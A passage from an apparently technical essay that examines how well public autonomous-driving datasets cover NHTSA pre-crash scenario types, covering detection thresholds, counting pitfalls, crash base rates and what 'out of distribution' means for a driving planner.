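| Running a red light | 4.3% | No record of the lights |
| Turning, same direction | 3.7% | Maneuver not available |
| Backing into another vehicle | 2.2% | No reversing vehicles |
| Following vehicle making a maneuver | 1.4% | No usable clips in which the ego vehicle changes lanes |
| Running a stop sign | 0.8% | No record of who had to stop |
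| Parking, same direction | 0.8% | No parked car that can pull out |
| Pedestrian with prior vehicle maneuver | 0.3% | No usable clips in which the ego vehicle turns |

The count would change with other data. *SinD 2.0* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes drone recordings of six Chinese intersections that include the timing of the traffic lights, which makes it possible to detect red-light running. It reports a rate of 18 percent for motor vehicles at one intersection in Chongqing. A rate that high suggests that some detections come from matching lanes to the wrong lights, a source of error the paper acknowledges. Still, the format can clearly represent red-light running, and adding it to the 16 types would raise the share from 57.8 to 62.1 percent.

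Li and colleagues also list nuScenes as having traffic-light information, which seems to contradict Zeng and colleagues. Both may be right, because a map can mark where a traffic light stands without recording when it was red. So a "yes" in a comparison table doesn't establish that the dataset can express a scenario type.

The 57.8 percent is the share of crash situations that the data in the public datasets could describe, not the share that the datasets contain. It doesn't show how often any of the 16 types occurs in nuScenes, or whether any occurrence was dangerous. For example, in a comparison with European and international test catalogs, Zeng and colleagues mark motorcycle scenarios as expressible but note that their own case sets contain no motorcycles. Their generator produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 16 types, but these scenarios are synthetic and don't add to what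 was recorded.

A coverage figure is also only useful together with its denominator. The same 16 types make up 43 percent of the full list and 70 percent of the types with another road user. They account for 58 percent of all crashes and 81 percent of the crashes with another road user.

### How the detection rule changes the count

Li and colleagues compared their recordings with eight other datasets by counting safety-critical events, which they define as pairs of road users whose time to collision or post-encroachment time falls below 3 seconds. Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving the spot where their paths cross and the other arriving there.

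They found 1,486 such events in nuScenes, and they list its duration as 320 hours and its density as 313 events per hour. These figures are inconsistent. At 313 events per hour, 1,486 events would take 4.7 hours, and 1,486 events in 320 hours would be fewer than 5 per hour. The last two columns of the next table show the same check for all nine datasets.

| Dataset | Events | Hours listed | Events per hour listed | Hours implied by the density | Events per hour from the listed hours |
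|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 1,486 | 320 | 313 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| Waymo Open Motion | about 145,000 | 574 | 1,320 | 110 | 253 |
| Argoverse 2 | about 115,000 | 763 | 1,506 | 76 | 151 |
| nuPlan | about 43,000 | 1,282 | 101 | 425 | 34 |
| highD (drone) | 827 | 16.5 | 50 | 16.7 | 50 |
| inD (drone) | 1,573 | 10 | 160 | 9.8 | 157 |
| INTERACTION (drone) | 19,478 | 16.5 | 1,524 | 12.8 | 1,180 |
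| SinD (drone) | 7,790 | 7 | 1,120 | 7.0 | 1,113 |
| SinD 2.0 (drone) | 32,682 | 22.8 | 1,453 | 22.5 | 1,433 |

The figures agree closely for every drone dataset except INTERACTION, but they differ widely for all four datasets recorded from vehicles. Li and colleagues call their figures for vehicle datasets approximate, but rounding can't explain a factor of 68. They probably counted events in only part of each vehicle dataset and divided by the length of that part. This explanation fits nuScenes well, since its 850 scenes with published labels last about 20 seconds each, or 4.7 hours in total.

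If so, the densities are usable, but the event totals don't describe the whole datasets. This affects the main comparison, because Argoverse 2 has slightly more events per hour than SinD 2.0 according to the listed densities, but SinD 2.0 has more than nine times as many when the event totals are divided by the listed hours.

Even the correct density would be a poor measure of danger, because a 3-second time-to-collision threshold includes a lot of ordinary driving. The next table shows how hard a driver approaching a stationary vehicle must brake to stop when the time to collision is 3 seconds, and the time to collision at which stopping requires braking at 4 m/s².

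| Speed | Braking needed at 3 s | Time to collision at which 4 m/s² is needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 0.9 m/s² | 0.7 s |
| 50 km/h | 2.3 m/s² | 1.7 s |
| 80 km/h | 3.7 m/s² | 2.8 s |

At city speeds, an event that only just meets the 3-second threshold would seem ordinary to most drivers. Li and colleagues also report an event ratio of 49 percent for nuScenes, presumably the share of candidate pairs that met the threshold. If so, the rule classifies about half of the candidates as critical, which is too many for it to be selecting only rare emergencies.

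The same rule leaves out situations that matter for the NHTSA list. It covers motor vehicles, motorcycles and cyclists, but not pedestrians. It ignores any road user that travels less than 2 meters in total, such as a car that waits at a red light for the whole recording. It also excludes routine car-following. The count is therefore almost no help in judging how well a dataset covers stopped lead vehicles or pedestrians. The rule also counts pairs in which neither road user is the ego vehicle. An event between two other cars may help train a model that predicts traffic, but it contains no example of the ego vehicle responding to danger.

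Stricter criteria yield far fewer events. The Indianapolis study described earlier found one potential conflict with a pedestrian about every 820 miles, or one every 27 hours at an average of 30 mph, compared with hundreds of events per hour in the data from Li and colleagues. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the Indianapolis vehicles recorded only conflicts with pedestrians while Li and colleagues counted pairs of other road users, but the difference gives an idea of how much the count depends on the definition of an event.

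A scenario definition that sounds strict can still admit easy cases. Zeng and colleagues first defined a braking threat as one in which the ego vehicle would hit the vehicle ahead if it didn't react. From 100 nuScenes cases, they generated 73 valid scenarios that met this definition. The median braking needed to avoid the collision was only 0.5 m/s², and just one scenario needed 2 m/s² or more. They then also required that the vehicle ahead brake to a stop and that the ego vehicle, when it may first respond, already need more than 4 m/s² to stop behind it with a safety margin. With these added requirements, 33 of 64 valid scenarios needed at least 2 m/s² to avoid contact. The first definition would be just as loose for recorded logs, because nearly every normal stop at a red light would have ended in a crash without braking.

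It therefore makes sense to report counts at several thresholds, such as 2, 4 and 6 m/s² of required braking. If the count falls from thousands to zero between 2 and 4 m/s², the dataset contains many ordinary stops but no emergencies, which a single count would not show.

### Two tools for automating the count

*SCENARIOCHARACTERIZATION* (Navarro, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source toolkit that applies the same measurements to different datasets. The user writes an adapter that converts a dataset to a common format. The toolkit then computes measures for each road user, such as acceleration and how hard its path is to predict, and for each pair, such as time to collision, following distance in seconds, and the deceleration needed to avoid a crash. It limits each measure with a threshold and combines the results in a weighted sum to score each road user and scene.

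The scores are good for finding candidates but less suitable for measuring coverage. They rank scenes by apparent danger and don't assign them to NHTSA types, so the user still needs a rule for each type. A scene's score is an average over the road users in it. If everyone else scores zero, the same near-crash adds one fifth as much to the score of a scene with 50 road users as to that of a scene with 10. Sorting by the highest individual score avoids this. Navarro and colleagues also recalibrate the thresholds and weights to each dataset, so a high score may mean only that a scene is dangerous compared with others in a calm dataset. Comparisons between datasets need fixed thresholds in physical units.

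The toolkit can also test what would have happened if someone hadn't reacted. It replaces one road user's recorded path with motion at constant velocity, recalculates the scores, and keeps the replacement that raises the danger most. This resembles NHTSA's braking tests, in which the driver does nothing. The method is good for finding scenes that could become tests, but its results shouldn't count toward severe coverage, because a driver who stopped gently behind a queue would also have crashed at constant velocity.

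Navarro and colleagues applied the toolkit to 5,000 scenes from each of three datasets. They left out nuScenes because it has too few labeled scenes for a sample of that size. The table gives the total number of pairs formed by the ego vehicle and another road user. In parentheses is the average number per scene, excluding the quarter of scenes with the fewest pairs and the quarter with the most.

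| Dataset | Scene length | With vehicles | With pedestrians | With cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo Open Motion | 9.1 s | 215,000 (31.5) | 18,000 (0.8) | 2,100 (0.0) |
| Argoverse 2 | 11.0 s | 144,000 (25.8) | 17,000 (1.1) | 4,500 (0.2) |
| nuPlan | 6.0 s | 127,000 (20.6) | 112,000 (3.5) | 2,500 (0.2) |

nuPlan has about six times as many pedestrian pairs as either of the others, even though its scenes are the shortest. But the ordinary average in nuPlan is 22 pedestrian pairs per scene, against a typical 3.5, so a minority of crowded scenes must supply most of them. Cyclists are scarce everywhere, and the typical Waymo scene has none near the ego vehicle. All of these are pairs of road users, most of them presumably harmless, so they bear on what is present and not on what is severe.

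A quite different approach is to analyze the video with a model. In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) at Stanford University and the self-driving company Nuro developed such a model. They used 95 conflict types from the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP2), a US study that recorded ordinary drivers in instrumented cars, rather than NHTSA's list. These types include single-vehicle conflicts, such as losing traction and leaving the road, which Zeng and colleagues excluded.

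To label camera footage, software first cuts it into clips of about 10 seconds wherever other sensors suggest an interesting event, such as hard deceleration. People label a small number of these clips. Yildiz and colleagues use the labeled clips to fine-tune a large vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to answer yes or no for each conflict definition. That model labels many more clips, but it takes a lot of computation to run. They therefore train a small model, SCOUT, to reproduce its answers from data that the vehicle's perception software has already computed.

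Yildiz and colleagues report that SCOUT is accurate and needs much less computation than the large model, but they caution that its performance depends on the quality of the large model's labels, since SCOUT learns the mistakes along with the correct answers. The first stage can also miss conflicts. If a child runs out behind the car and the driver never brakes, the sensors may register nothing unusual, and the clip won't reach the later stages. SCOUT's results also can't be compared directly with a count of NHTSA types until someone maps the 95 conflicts to the 37 crash types.

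### Errors that inflate coverage

The most common error is to count clips instead of independent events. Suppose a car takes 20 seconds to approach a queue and stop. A program that cuts the recording into 5-second clips, starting a new one every half second, produces 31 clips of one stop. Splitting such clips at random between training and test data causes a further problem, because a planner will then be tested on events that were also in its training data.

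Generated scenarios can mislead in the same way. Zeng and colleagues report four valid scenarios for the stopped lead vehicle, all derived from a single 5-second window of driving. They publish the number of windows next to the number of scenarios, a practice worth copying. For recordings, a reasonable rule is to merge hits that involve the same road users within a few seconds into one event, then report how many separate drives and locations the events came from.

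When a scenario type is rare, most of the clips that a vision-language model labels as that type can be false positives. Suppose 100 of 100,000 clips contain a head-on conflict, and a model finds 95 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of the other clips. It returns 95 real conflicts and 999 false ones, so fewer than one in eleven flagged clips is real. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because a model that always answered "no" would be right 99.9 percent of the time and find no conflicts.

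False hits also make every type on the list appear to be in the dataset. To correct this, people need to check every hit for a rare type, along with a random sample of the clips the model rejected, because the hits don't include what it missed. Labels from fixed rules need the same check. Li and colleagues describe their risk labels as an index for finding scenarios, and leave a larger manual audit and a study of the thresholds for later.

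Unweighted coverage counts the lead vehicle accelerating, a rare crash type, as much as the lead vehicle stopped. Weighting by crash share corrects this but understates deadly crash types. A dataset without pedestrians loses less than 1 percentage point of coverage when weighted by crash share but about 6 points when weighted by functional years lost, so both weightings are worth reporting.

The last table shows part of a coverage report for an invented dataset with 50 hours of driving. It counts independent events in which the ego vehicle is the one that must respond.

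| Type | Share of crashes | Events | Events needing more than 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead vehicle stopped | 16.4% | 4,200 | 6 |
| Lead vehicle decelerating | 7.2% | 2,900 | 9 |
| Changing lanes | 5.7% | 640 | 3 |
| Running a red light | 4.3% | Not expressible | Not expressible |
| Left turn across oncoming traffic, no signals | 3.2% | 85 | 0 |
| Pedestrian without prior maneuver | 0.7% | 310 | 1 |

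These six types account for 37.5 percent of crashes, and the ones that appear in the dataset account for 33.2 percent. Severe coverage is 30.0 percent if a type needs only one severe event to count as covered, and 23.6 percent if it needs five. No particular minimum is correct, but a single event gives a planner no examples of the same emergency at other speeds or distances, so the minimum should be stated and should probably be well above one.

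Changing a "not expressible" entry to zero would be a mistake, because the drivers may have encountered many red-light runners that the logs can't identify. Even when the logs can identify a scenario, a count of zero doesn't mean it never happens. If 50 hours of driving contain no severe left turns, the true rate could still be as high as one every 17 hours, at the 95 percent confidence level.

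## Why recorded driving lacks these scenarios

A count of zero is the normal result for most crash types, because a vehicle typically covers hundreds of thousands of miles between crashes. According to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), US police reported 6,180,241 crashes that year, and vehicles covered 3,294,031 million miles:

6,180,241 / 3,294,031 million miles = 1.88 crashes per million miles

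Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so an individual vehicle is in a crash more often than this. The National Safety Council cites NHTSA's estimate of 10,945,000 vehicles involved in crashes, which gives 3.32 per million miles, or one crash every 301,000 miles for an individual vehicle. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (Ali, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) reports almost the same rate, 3.25, for light passenger vehicles from 2010 to 2019.

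The higher rate is right for estimating how often the ego vehicle crashes in any role. The lower rate is right for a single role, such as the car that hits a stopped vehicle, because each crash usually has only one such car.

*nuScenes* (2019) describes 15 hours of source driving that covered 242 km, an average of 16 km/h. The published dataset has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, or 5.6 hours, which is about 90 km (56 miles) at that speed. The table shows how many events to expect in 56 miles and in the 6,391,012 miles of driving that Waymo searched in an example discussed below. The last row uses the near-crash rate that Ali and colleagues calculated for the ordinary drivers in SHRP2.

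| Event | Rate per million miles | nuScenes | nuScenes, type with a 1% share | 6.4 million miles | 6.4 million miles, type with a 1% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash, ego vehicle in one particular role | 1.88 | 1 in 9,600 | 1 in 960,000 | 12 | 0.12 |
| Police-reported crash, ego vehicle in any role | 3.32 | 1 in 5,400 | 1 in 540,000 | 21 | 0.21 |
| Near-crash | 191 | 1 in 94 | 1 in 9,400 | 1,220 | 12 |

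It would take about 5,400 datasets the size of nuScenes to expect one police-reported crash, so nuScenes could contain no crashes even if nobody removed any. Even near-crashes are so rare that a random sample of its size would probably contain none.

The calculation assumes that the recordings are a random sample of average US driving, which they are not. About half of the country's crashes are never reported to the police. NSC estimates that 23.3 million vehicles a year are in crashes, including unreported ones, and using that estimate would roughly double the crash figures. Dense city streets may also have more crashes per mile than the national average. But even at ten times the average rate, a dataset the size of nuScenes would have only about a 1 in 540 chance of containing a police-reported crash.

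### How Waymo searched 6.4 million miles

A company with a large fleet can search its driving logs for rare events. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo did this to build a public dataset of "long-tail" scenarios. Software had labeled the objects in the logs with their positions, tracks and predicted movements. Waymo combined rules based on these labels with searches by a multimodal language model, then had people review the results.

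To check the method, Xu and colleagues applied it to a recent set of logs:

1. The logs covered 6,391,012 miles.
2. The automatic search kept 6,888 miles, or 0.11 percent.
3. Human reviewers kept about 30 percent of that, or roughly 2,070 miles.

The result is 0.03 percent of the miles driven, about one mile in 3,100. This percentage depends on the search criteria. The reviewers could only remove candidates, so the count excludes any event that the automatic search missed.

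These events are much more common than near-crashes. If the vehicles averaged 30 mph, 2,070 miles would make about 12,400 long-tail segments of 20 seconds, or one for every 515 miles of all the driving recorded. SHRP2 drivers had a near-crash about once every 5,200 miles, so most of the long-tail segments probably show something unusual that the vehicle handled without an emergency.

The published dataset contains 4,021 segments, which Xu and colleagues sort into 11 clusters. They report a total of about 12 hours, although 4,021 segments of 20 seconds would last 22 hours. The next table approximately matches the clusters with NHTSA's crash types.

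| Cluster | Situations that Waymo looked for | Closest crash types |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Road closures, workers directing traffic, abnormal road surfaces | None |
| Intersection | Turns with poor visibility or heavy traffic, complex stop-sign interactions, road users who violate signals, cable cars | Crossing paths (7 types) |
| Pedestrians | People who are hard to see, behave unexpectedly or act unsafely | Pedestrian (2) |
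| Cyclists | Cyclists who lose control, groups of cyclists | Pedalcyclist (2) |
| Multi-lane maneuvers | Passing a blocked vehicle, merging on a freeway, vehicles that come too close | Changing lanes, drifting |
| Single-lane maneuvers | Overtaking on a narrow road, vehicles with open doors | Opposite direction with a maneuver; none for open doors |
| Cut-ins | Vehicles that cut across from an oncoming or neighboring lane | Changing lanes, left turn across oncoming traffic |
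| Foreign object debris | Animals, debris, floods, roadside fires | Animal (2), striking an object (2) |
| Special vehicles | Emergency vehicles that block the road or require the ego vehicle to pull over | None |
| Spotlight | Unusual objects that Google's Gemini model finds in the logs | No fixed type |
| Others | Everything else | No fixed type |

No cluster corresponds to the rear-end, control-loss, road-departure or backing types, which together make up about half of all crashes by the 2004 shares. The dataset probably still contains some rear-end conflicts, because the vehicle drives straight ahead in most segments, and Xu and colleagues note that these segments include hard braking and emergency swerves. But a developer can't use the cluster labels to find or count those conflicts.

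The mismatch comes from different ideas of what is rare. A flock of birds on the road looks unusual from the start, but a stopped car in the lane looks ordinary until a driver fails to brake for it. Xu and colleagues measured rarity by prompting Gemini to score front-camera footage from 0 to 100 based on complexity, risk and long-tail factors. Such a score could easily miss an approach that looks ordinary until it becomes an emergency in the last second.

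WOD-E2E is therefore closer to NHTSA's behavioral competencies than to its crash types. It has clusters for construction zones and emergency vehicles, two of the three areas in which robotaxis attracted regulators' attention in 2026. It is more useful to developers for examples of those than for examples of a driver braking late behind a stopped car.

### How collection and processing widen the gap

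Yildiz and colleagues attribute the imbalance in driving datasets to how often events actually occur, not to collection bias. The base rate supports this for crashes, but the way companies record, cut and process their data also removes or hides other scenarios.

Test drivers and automated vehicles try to avoid conflict, so they probably have fewer near-crashes per mile than the SHRP2 drivers did. A direct test would compare a recording fleet with ordinary drivers on the same roads, but the nearest evidence compares automated vehicles with other automated vehicles. In *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) compared the movements of driverless taxis they had filmed from a helicopter in Phoenix in January 2023 with those in Waymo's public motion data.

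Zhang and colleagues examined how vehicles moved off at traffic lights, followed other cars and changed lanes. In all three situations, the Phoenix driving fell outside the range of behavior in the public dataset, which contained too few short gaps and abrupt decelerations. The researchers corrected their helicopter footage for measurement error, so noise is unlikely to explain the difference.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can't isolate the cause of the difference. The public recordings come from several cities and predate 2021, while the Phoenix data come from a later version of the driving software, in clear weather. Still, estimates of how hard automated vehicles brake will probably be too low if they are based on the Waymo data.

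Recorded driving may lack these scenarios partly because Waymo's software estimates each object's position from both earlier and later frames. This smoothing removes sensor noise, but it can also make a severe event look moderate in the published tracks. For example, if a car brakes at 8 m/s² for half a second and then releases the brake, its braking averaged over one second is only 4 m/s². Real smoothing methods are more sophisticated than this average, but the risk is similar.

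*CausalDriveBench* (2026) notes that the nuScenes recordings come from dense traffic in Boston and Singapore. The source logs average 16 km/h, though this includes time spent standing still, so some of the driving was much faster. A car braking at 8 m/s² stops in 1.3 meters from that average speed, compared with 31 meters from 80 km/h. Slow city traffic offers few chances to record the control-loss and road-departure crashes that account for 30 percent of the functional years lost.

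City traffic also changes the mix of conflicts that do occur. In *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026) found relatively many interactions between vehicles in adjacent lanes in nuScenes. Lane-change conflicts were correspondingly overrepresented in the crashes they generated from these scenes. The nuScenes team chose some scenes for their weather, lighting and location. This selection increases variety but can't add roads where the vehicles never drove.

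**Short clips.** The Waymo motion data consist of 20-second segments, which Waymo cuts further to 9 seconds for one of its prediction challenges. Suppose an emergency takes 6 seconds from the first visible sign of danger to the outcome. If someone cuts a long recording into consecutive 9-second clips, the whole event will fit into one clip only a third of the time:

(9 − 6) / 9 = 33%

With 20-second clips, the share rises to 70 percent. A company can avoid this problem by centering the clip on the event, but only if it has already found the event. Short clips also leave out what happened earlier. Zhang and colleagues point out that a 20-second segment can't show a whole sequence of lane changes or how a driver's following distance changed over several traffic lights.

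The 1,000 scenes in nuScenes were picked by hand for being "interesting", for example because traffic was dense. Dense traffic suits a perception dataset because it provides many objects to detect, but it also keeps speeds down.

*Argoverse 2* (2023) describes how recordings were selected for its motion forecasting dataset. Software scored each road user on its type, its movement, the complexity of the map, the other road users around it and its relation to the ego vehicle. Every published 11-second window had to contain at least one high-scoring road user that the sensors observed throughout. A child who steps out from behind a parked van 2 seconds before the car arrives can't meet that condition. The child may still appear in a window that qualified because of another road user, but the selection doesn't favor such cases.

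Some recordings contain almost no interaction. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ego vehicle never moves in 20.44 percent of the Waymo motion slices. In 30.39 percent of the initial frames, no other road user is within 10 meters. The two groups may overlap, so the percentages shouldn't be added.

The stationary slices are of little use for training a planner because the recorded action is always to stay put. The 10-meter figure is less informative, because a car at 50 km/h covers 10 meters in 0.7 seconds, so any hazard it can still brake for must be farther away. A scene with a truck stopped 40 meters ahead would count as having nobody nearby.

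Far fewer scenes look empty when the distance limits are wider. *CausalDriveBench* took about 3,400 samples from nuScenes and discarded only 211, or 6 percent. The discarded samples either had no vehicle within 30 meters and no pedestrian or cyclist within 20 meters, or showed the ego vehicle behaving in a way that nothing visible could explain.

Wu and colleagues also started simulations from logged Waymo scenes, with several driving programs controlling the vehicles. The ego vehicle's time to collision fell below 3 seconds in only 1.26 percent of the runs, and the ego vehicle caused a collision in 0.15 percent. This suggests that the logged starting positions seldom lead to danger when all the vehicles drive normally. But the simulation covered only a 64-meter square centered on the ego vehicle, so it left out hazards that a fast vehicle would need to notice from farther away.

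A dataset may record an event but lack the labels needed to recognize it. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that 71.7 percent of traffic-signal states in the raw Waymo motion data are unknown or missing. If the gaps were random, an analyst could identify at most about 28 percent of red-light violations from the recorded signals. Zeng and colleagues could not obtain several maneuvers from their converted data, including reversing vehicles.

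Animals pose a different problem because many tools use only the tracks of vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. A deer may be clearly visible on camera but absent from the tracks. Xu and colleagues similarly note that time to collision is hard to define for a flock of birds. Animal crashes made up 5.5 percent of the 2004 total, more than the pedestrian and cyclist types combined, but involved far fewer deaths.

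### Sources that do contain crashes

Crash data are plentiful, but most lack the vehicle's sensor data of the scene and a good response to it, both of which are needed to train a planner.

| Source | What it contains | What it lacks for training a planner |
|---|---|---|
| FARS | Every fatal crash, about 32,000 a year from 2010 to 2019 | Continuous tracks and sensor data |
| CRSS, and GES before it | A yearly sample of about 51,000 police-reported crashes of all severities | Continuous tracks and sensor data |
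| Crash Investigation Sampling System | Detailed investigations at 40 sites, mainly of crashes after which a passenger vehicle was towed | Recordings of the full traffic scene |
| SHRP2 | About 2,000 crashes and 7,000 near-crashes, with video, radar, speed and acceleration | Complete tracks of all surrounding road users; newer vehicles and roads |
| Dashcam video | The visible approach to a crash, often from a single camera | Reliable distances and speeds, views to the side and rear, known crash rates |
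| California reports on automated vehicles | More than 600 crash reports | The vehicle's logs |

The Crash Investigation Sampling System sends investigators to crashes instead of relying only on the police. NHTSA's *Overview of the 2024 Crash Investigation Sampling System* (2025) describes an expansion from 32 to 40 sites and the addition of crashes involving people outside vehicles. Investigators collect extra detail that helps explain a crash, but they arrive after it is over.

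SHRP2 comes closest to supplying the missing scenarios. More than 3,500 people drove instrumented vehicles between 2010 and 2013, covering about 34 million miles in six US locations. Software flagged hard braking, swerves and similar signs of trouble, and analysts watched the video to confirm each crash or near-crash. They also labeled about 32,000 randomly chosen moments of ordinary driving for comparison.

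The study's crash rate was 47 per million miles, about 14 times the police-reported rate for light vehicles, probably mostly because it included minor crashes that are never reported to the police. Ali and colleagues found that crashes involving no other road user made up a much larger share of SHRP2 crashes than of police-reported crashes. The 2,000 crashes are therefore less varied and generally less serious than one might expect from their number.

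Even a good recording of a crash is of limited use as an example to imitate, because in many crashes the driver responded too late or not at all, so the recording doesn't show a response that would have worked. Near-crashes are more useful because the evasive maneuver succeeded, although a better driver might have started it earlier.

Near-crashes, however, involve a different mix of scenarios from crashes. Ali and colleagues found that turns at intersections accounted for 27.3 percent of vehicles in non-fatal police-reported crashes, but only 12.7 percent of SHRP2 near-crashes. The sources' definitions differ somewhat, but a developer who trained only on near-crashes would probably still see too few turning conflicts.

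The same analysis found more than 2.1 million turns in the SHRP2 recordings and about 770 near-crashes that involved a turn, or roughly one near-crash for every 2,700 turns. The rate for the recorded driver's own turns must be lower, because some of the near-crashes involved another vehicle turning. The ordinary turns show the normal range of speeds and cornering forces. When Ali and colleagues convert a crash record into a simulated test, they use these values to fill in what the police report leaves out.

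Access to the SHRP2 data is also limited. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute holds the data, and an industry partnership that funded the analysis gives its members access to a curated version. Most academic planners train on public datasets instead.

These sources are hard to combine into one training set because each describes crashes in a different form. Peng and colleagues found that only a small fraction of the available crash data had complete and consistent tracks, so they used reconstructed SHRP2 crashes as a small set of examples to guide their scenario generator, not as its main training data.

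Researchers also look for near misses in automated-vehicle logs, but the term can mean something much milder there. Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025), in *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, analyzed Argoverse 2 recordings from 28 sites along Biscayne Boulevard in Miami. They projected each pair of vehicles forward with constant steering and acceleration and calculated when the two would touch. They then estimated crash risk from the shortest time in each window of driving, using extreme value theory, a branch of statistics for estimating rare outcomes.

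Every window with an interaction has a shortest time, even if the drivers were never in danger. The method can estimate how crash risk varies along a street from data without crashes, but it doesn't show that Argoverse 2 contains many real near-crashes, and it doesn't produce new examples of drivers escaping them.

### Would larger datasets close the gap?

The obvious objection is that all this will solve itself as datasets grow. Public datasets would have to grow enormously. Suppose a developer wants 100 near-crashes of a type that makes up 1 percent of all near-crashes. At the SHRP2 rate, this would take about 52 million miles:

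100 / (191.3 × 0.01) ≈ 52 million miles

At an average of 30 mph, that is 1.7 million hours of driving. At the same rate, the 574 hours in the Waymo motion dataset would include about three near-crashes of all types combined. Zhang and colleagues note that the dataset has contained the same 103,354 segments since 2021, while later versions added maps, laser-scanner data and other information about the same drives.

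Most of the newer public datasets select, supplement or alter recorded driving instead of only collecting more of it. WOD-E2E relies on a search through a much larger private collection, and the SinD 2.0 drone recordings from 2026 add traffic-light timing. Peng and colleagues synthesized more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes from nuScenes scenes. This suggests that the datasets' creators don't expect a larger sample of ordinary driving to be enough.

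The objection is stronger for companies with large fleets. The 52 million miles needed at the SHRP2 rate is only about eight times the distance Waymo searched in its check, so a large operator could plausibly collect dozens of examples of even a fairly rare near-crash type. Automated vehicles may have fewer near-crashes than the SHRP2 drivers, which would raise the distance needed. But other drivers will still pull out in front of them, and a larger fleet will record more of those events.

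A bigger fleet also records more ordinary driving. Xu and colleagues describe Waymo's database as spanning millions of miles, the vast majority of them routine. If long-tail events make up 0.03 percent of the miles, recording ten times as much driving gives ten times as many events, but their share stays at 0.03 percent. A planner trained on the whole collection with equal weights would still learn almost entirely from routine driving. To benefit from the extra events, the developer needs a search that can recognize them and then has to give them more weight in training.

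Rare scenario types can have few examples even when researchers deliberately collect dangerous events. *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025) cites a Shanghai study that identified 536 crashes and near-crashes in recordings of everyday driving. These covered 23 pre-crash types, an average of about 23 events per type, and dividing them further by speed, weather or the role of the ego vehicle would leave fewer in each group.

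Recording more miles won't capture scenarios that occur only outside the places and conditions in which a fleet operates. A robotaxi service that drives only on city streets and suspends operation when it snows could record a billion miles without capturing a car sliding off an icy bend on a rural road.

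## Deciding whether a missing scenario is out of distribution

A recording can be out of distribution for one driving model but not for another. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six driving models on the same nuScenes frames. It classes the frames as out of distribution for four of the models, which had learned from other recordings or from a simulator. The other two had trained partly on nuScenes material. A claim that "cut-ins are out of distribution" therefore has no definite meaning unless it specifies the model and its training data.

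To make this precise, let x be a scene and y the correct action in it. The training data follow a distribution p_train, and the scenes that the planner meets in use follow another, p_deploy. They can differ in three ways:

| Difference | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero support | p_train(x) = 0 but p_deploy(x) > 0 | A planner trained only on freeways meets a pedestrian crossing |
| Low density | p_train(x) is above zero but very small | Three examples of a red-light runner in a million scenes |
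| Changed relation | p_train(y given x) ≠ p_deploy(y given x) | A right turn on red, legal in most of the US but not in New York City unless a sign allows it |

A scene is out of distribution for a planner in the first two cases. Comparing scenes can't detect the third case, because the junction may look the same in both cities even though the correct action differs.

Some authors use the term more broadly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) starts from the ODD and gives the example of a vehicle developed for Europe encountering a Chinese traffic sign. But the ODD can include conditions missing from the training data, such as 80 km/h roads when the data contain nothing above 60 km/h, or exclude conditions that are common in the data, such as snow. The first mismatch is the dangerous one, because the vehicle will drive on those roads.

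### How an average hides a rare scenario

Suppose two planners each handle a million scenes, of which 100 are emergencies with a stopped vehicle ahead. The errors below are squared distances from the correct path, as in the earlier training formula. All the numbers are invented.

| | Scenes | Error, planner A | Error, planner B | Crashes, A | Crashes, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 999,900 | 0.25 m² | 0.24 m² | 0 | 0 |
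| Emergencies | 100 | 0.25 m² | 25 m² | 5 | 60 |
| Average error, total crashes | 1,000,000 | 0.2500 m² | 0.2425 m² | 5 | 60 |

Planner B has the lower average error, so training would prefer it, although it crashes twelve times as often. Expected harm gives the opposite ranking:

expected harm = Σ p_deploy(type) × P(crash given type) × harm per crash

In the 2004 data, a crash with a stopped lead vehicle caused an average loss of 0.25 functional years, so the total loss is 1.25 years for planner A and 15 years for planner B. If the logs contained none of the 100 emergencies, planner B's average error would be 0.24 m² and the training results would contain no sign of a problem.

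### A familiar scene with an unfamiliar response

Two events of the same crash type can give a planner very different images, speeds and positions as input. A planner's training data may include thousands of stopped cars but none 31 meters ahead when its own vehicle is traveling at 80 km/h, the last moment to brake in the earlier calculation. The data would then include the crash type but no severe examples of it.

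*Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a test in which several of these things change together. The researchers trained the planner on city streets, intersections and roundabouts, then tested it on other scenario types, in separate parts of the map, at up to 90 km/h. The planner's input is an overhead image in which pixel values encode speed, so the higher speeds produce values that weren't in its training data. The image also extends only 96 meters ahead. A comfortable stop from 90 km/h, at 3 m/s², takes 104 meters, so the planner can't stop comfortably for an obstacle that has just come into view. If it fails, the cause could be the scenario type, the speed or the short view.

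Driving data often include the scene but not the evasive action. In *RCG*, Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025) selected 144 scenarios from about 1,000 surveillance videos of crashes and labeled what 385 of the road users did. They recorded 142 cases of braking and 86 of swerving that made the situation safer, and 83 in which someone made it worse by not reacting. They argue that datasets such as Waymo Open Motion don't represent these behaviors because the data come from non-critical driving. Zhang and colleagues likewise found a shortage of abrupt decelerations in the Waymo data. The *RCG* counts don't measure how often road users behave in these ways, because the researchers chose videos that showed reactions and left out unavoidable collisions.

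### How small errors lead to unfamiliar states

A planner can also reach states unlike those in its training data during a scenario that the data cover well, as in the earlier example of braking half a second late. Its next action is then less reliable, so the error may grow. The planner's behavior therefore helps determine p_deploy.

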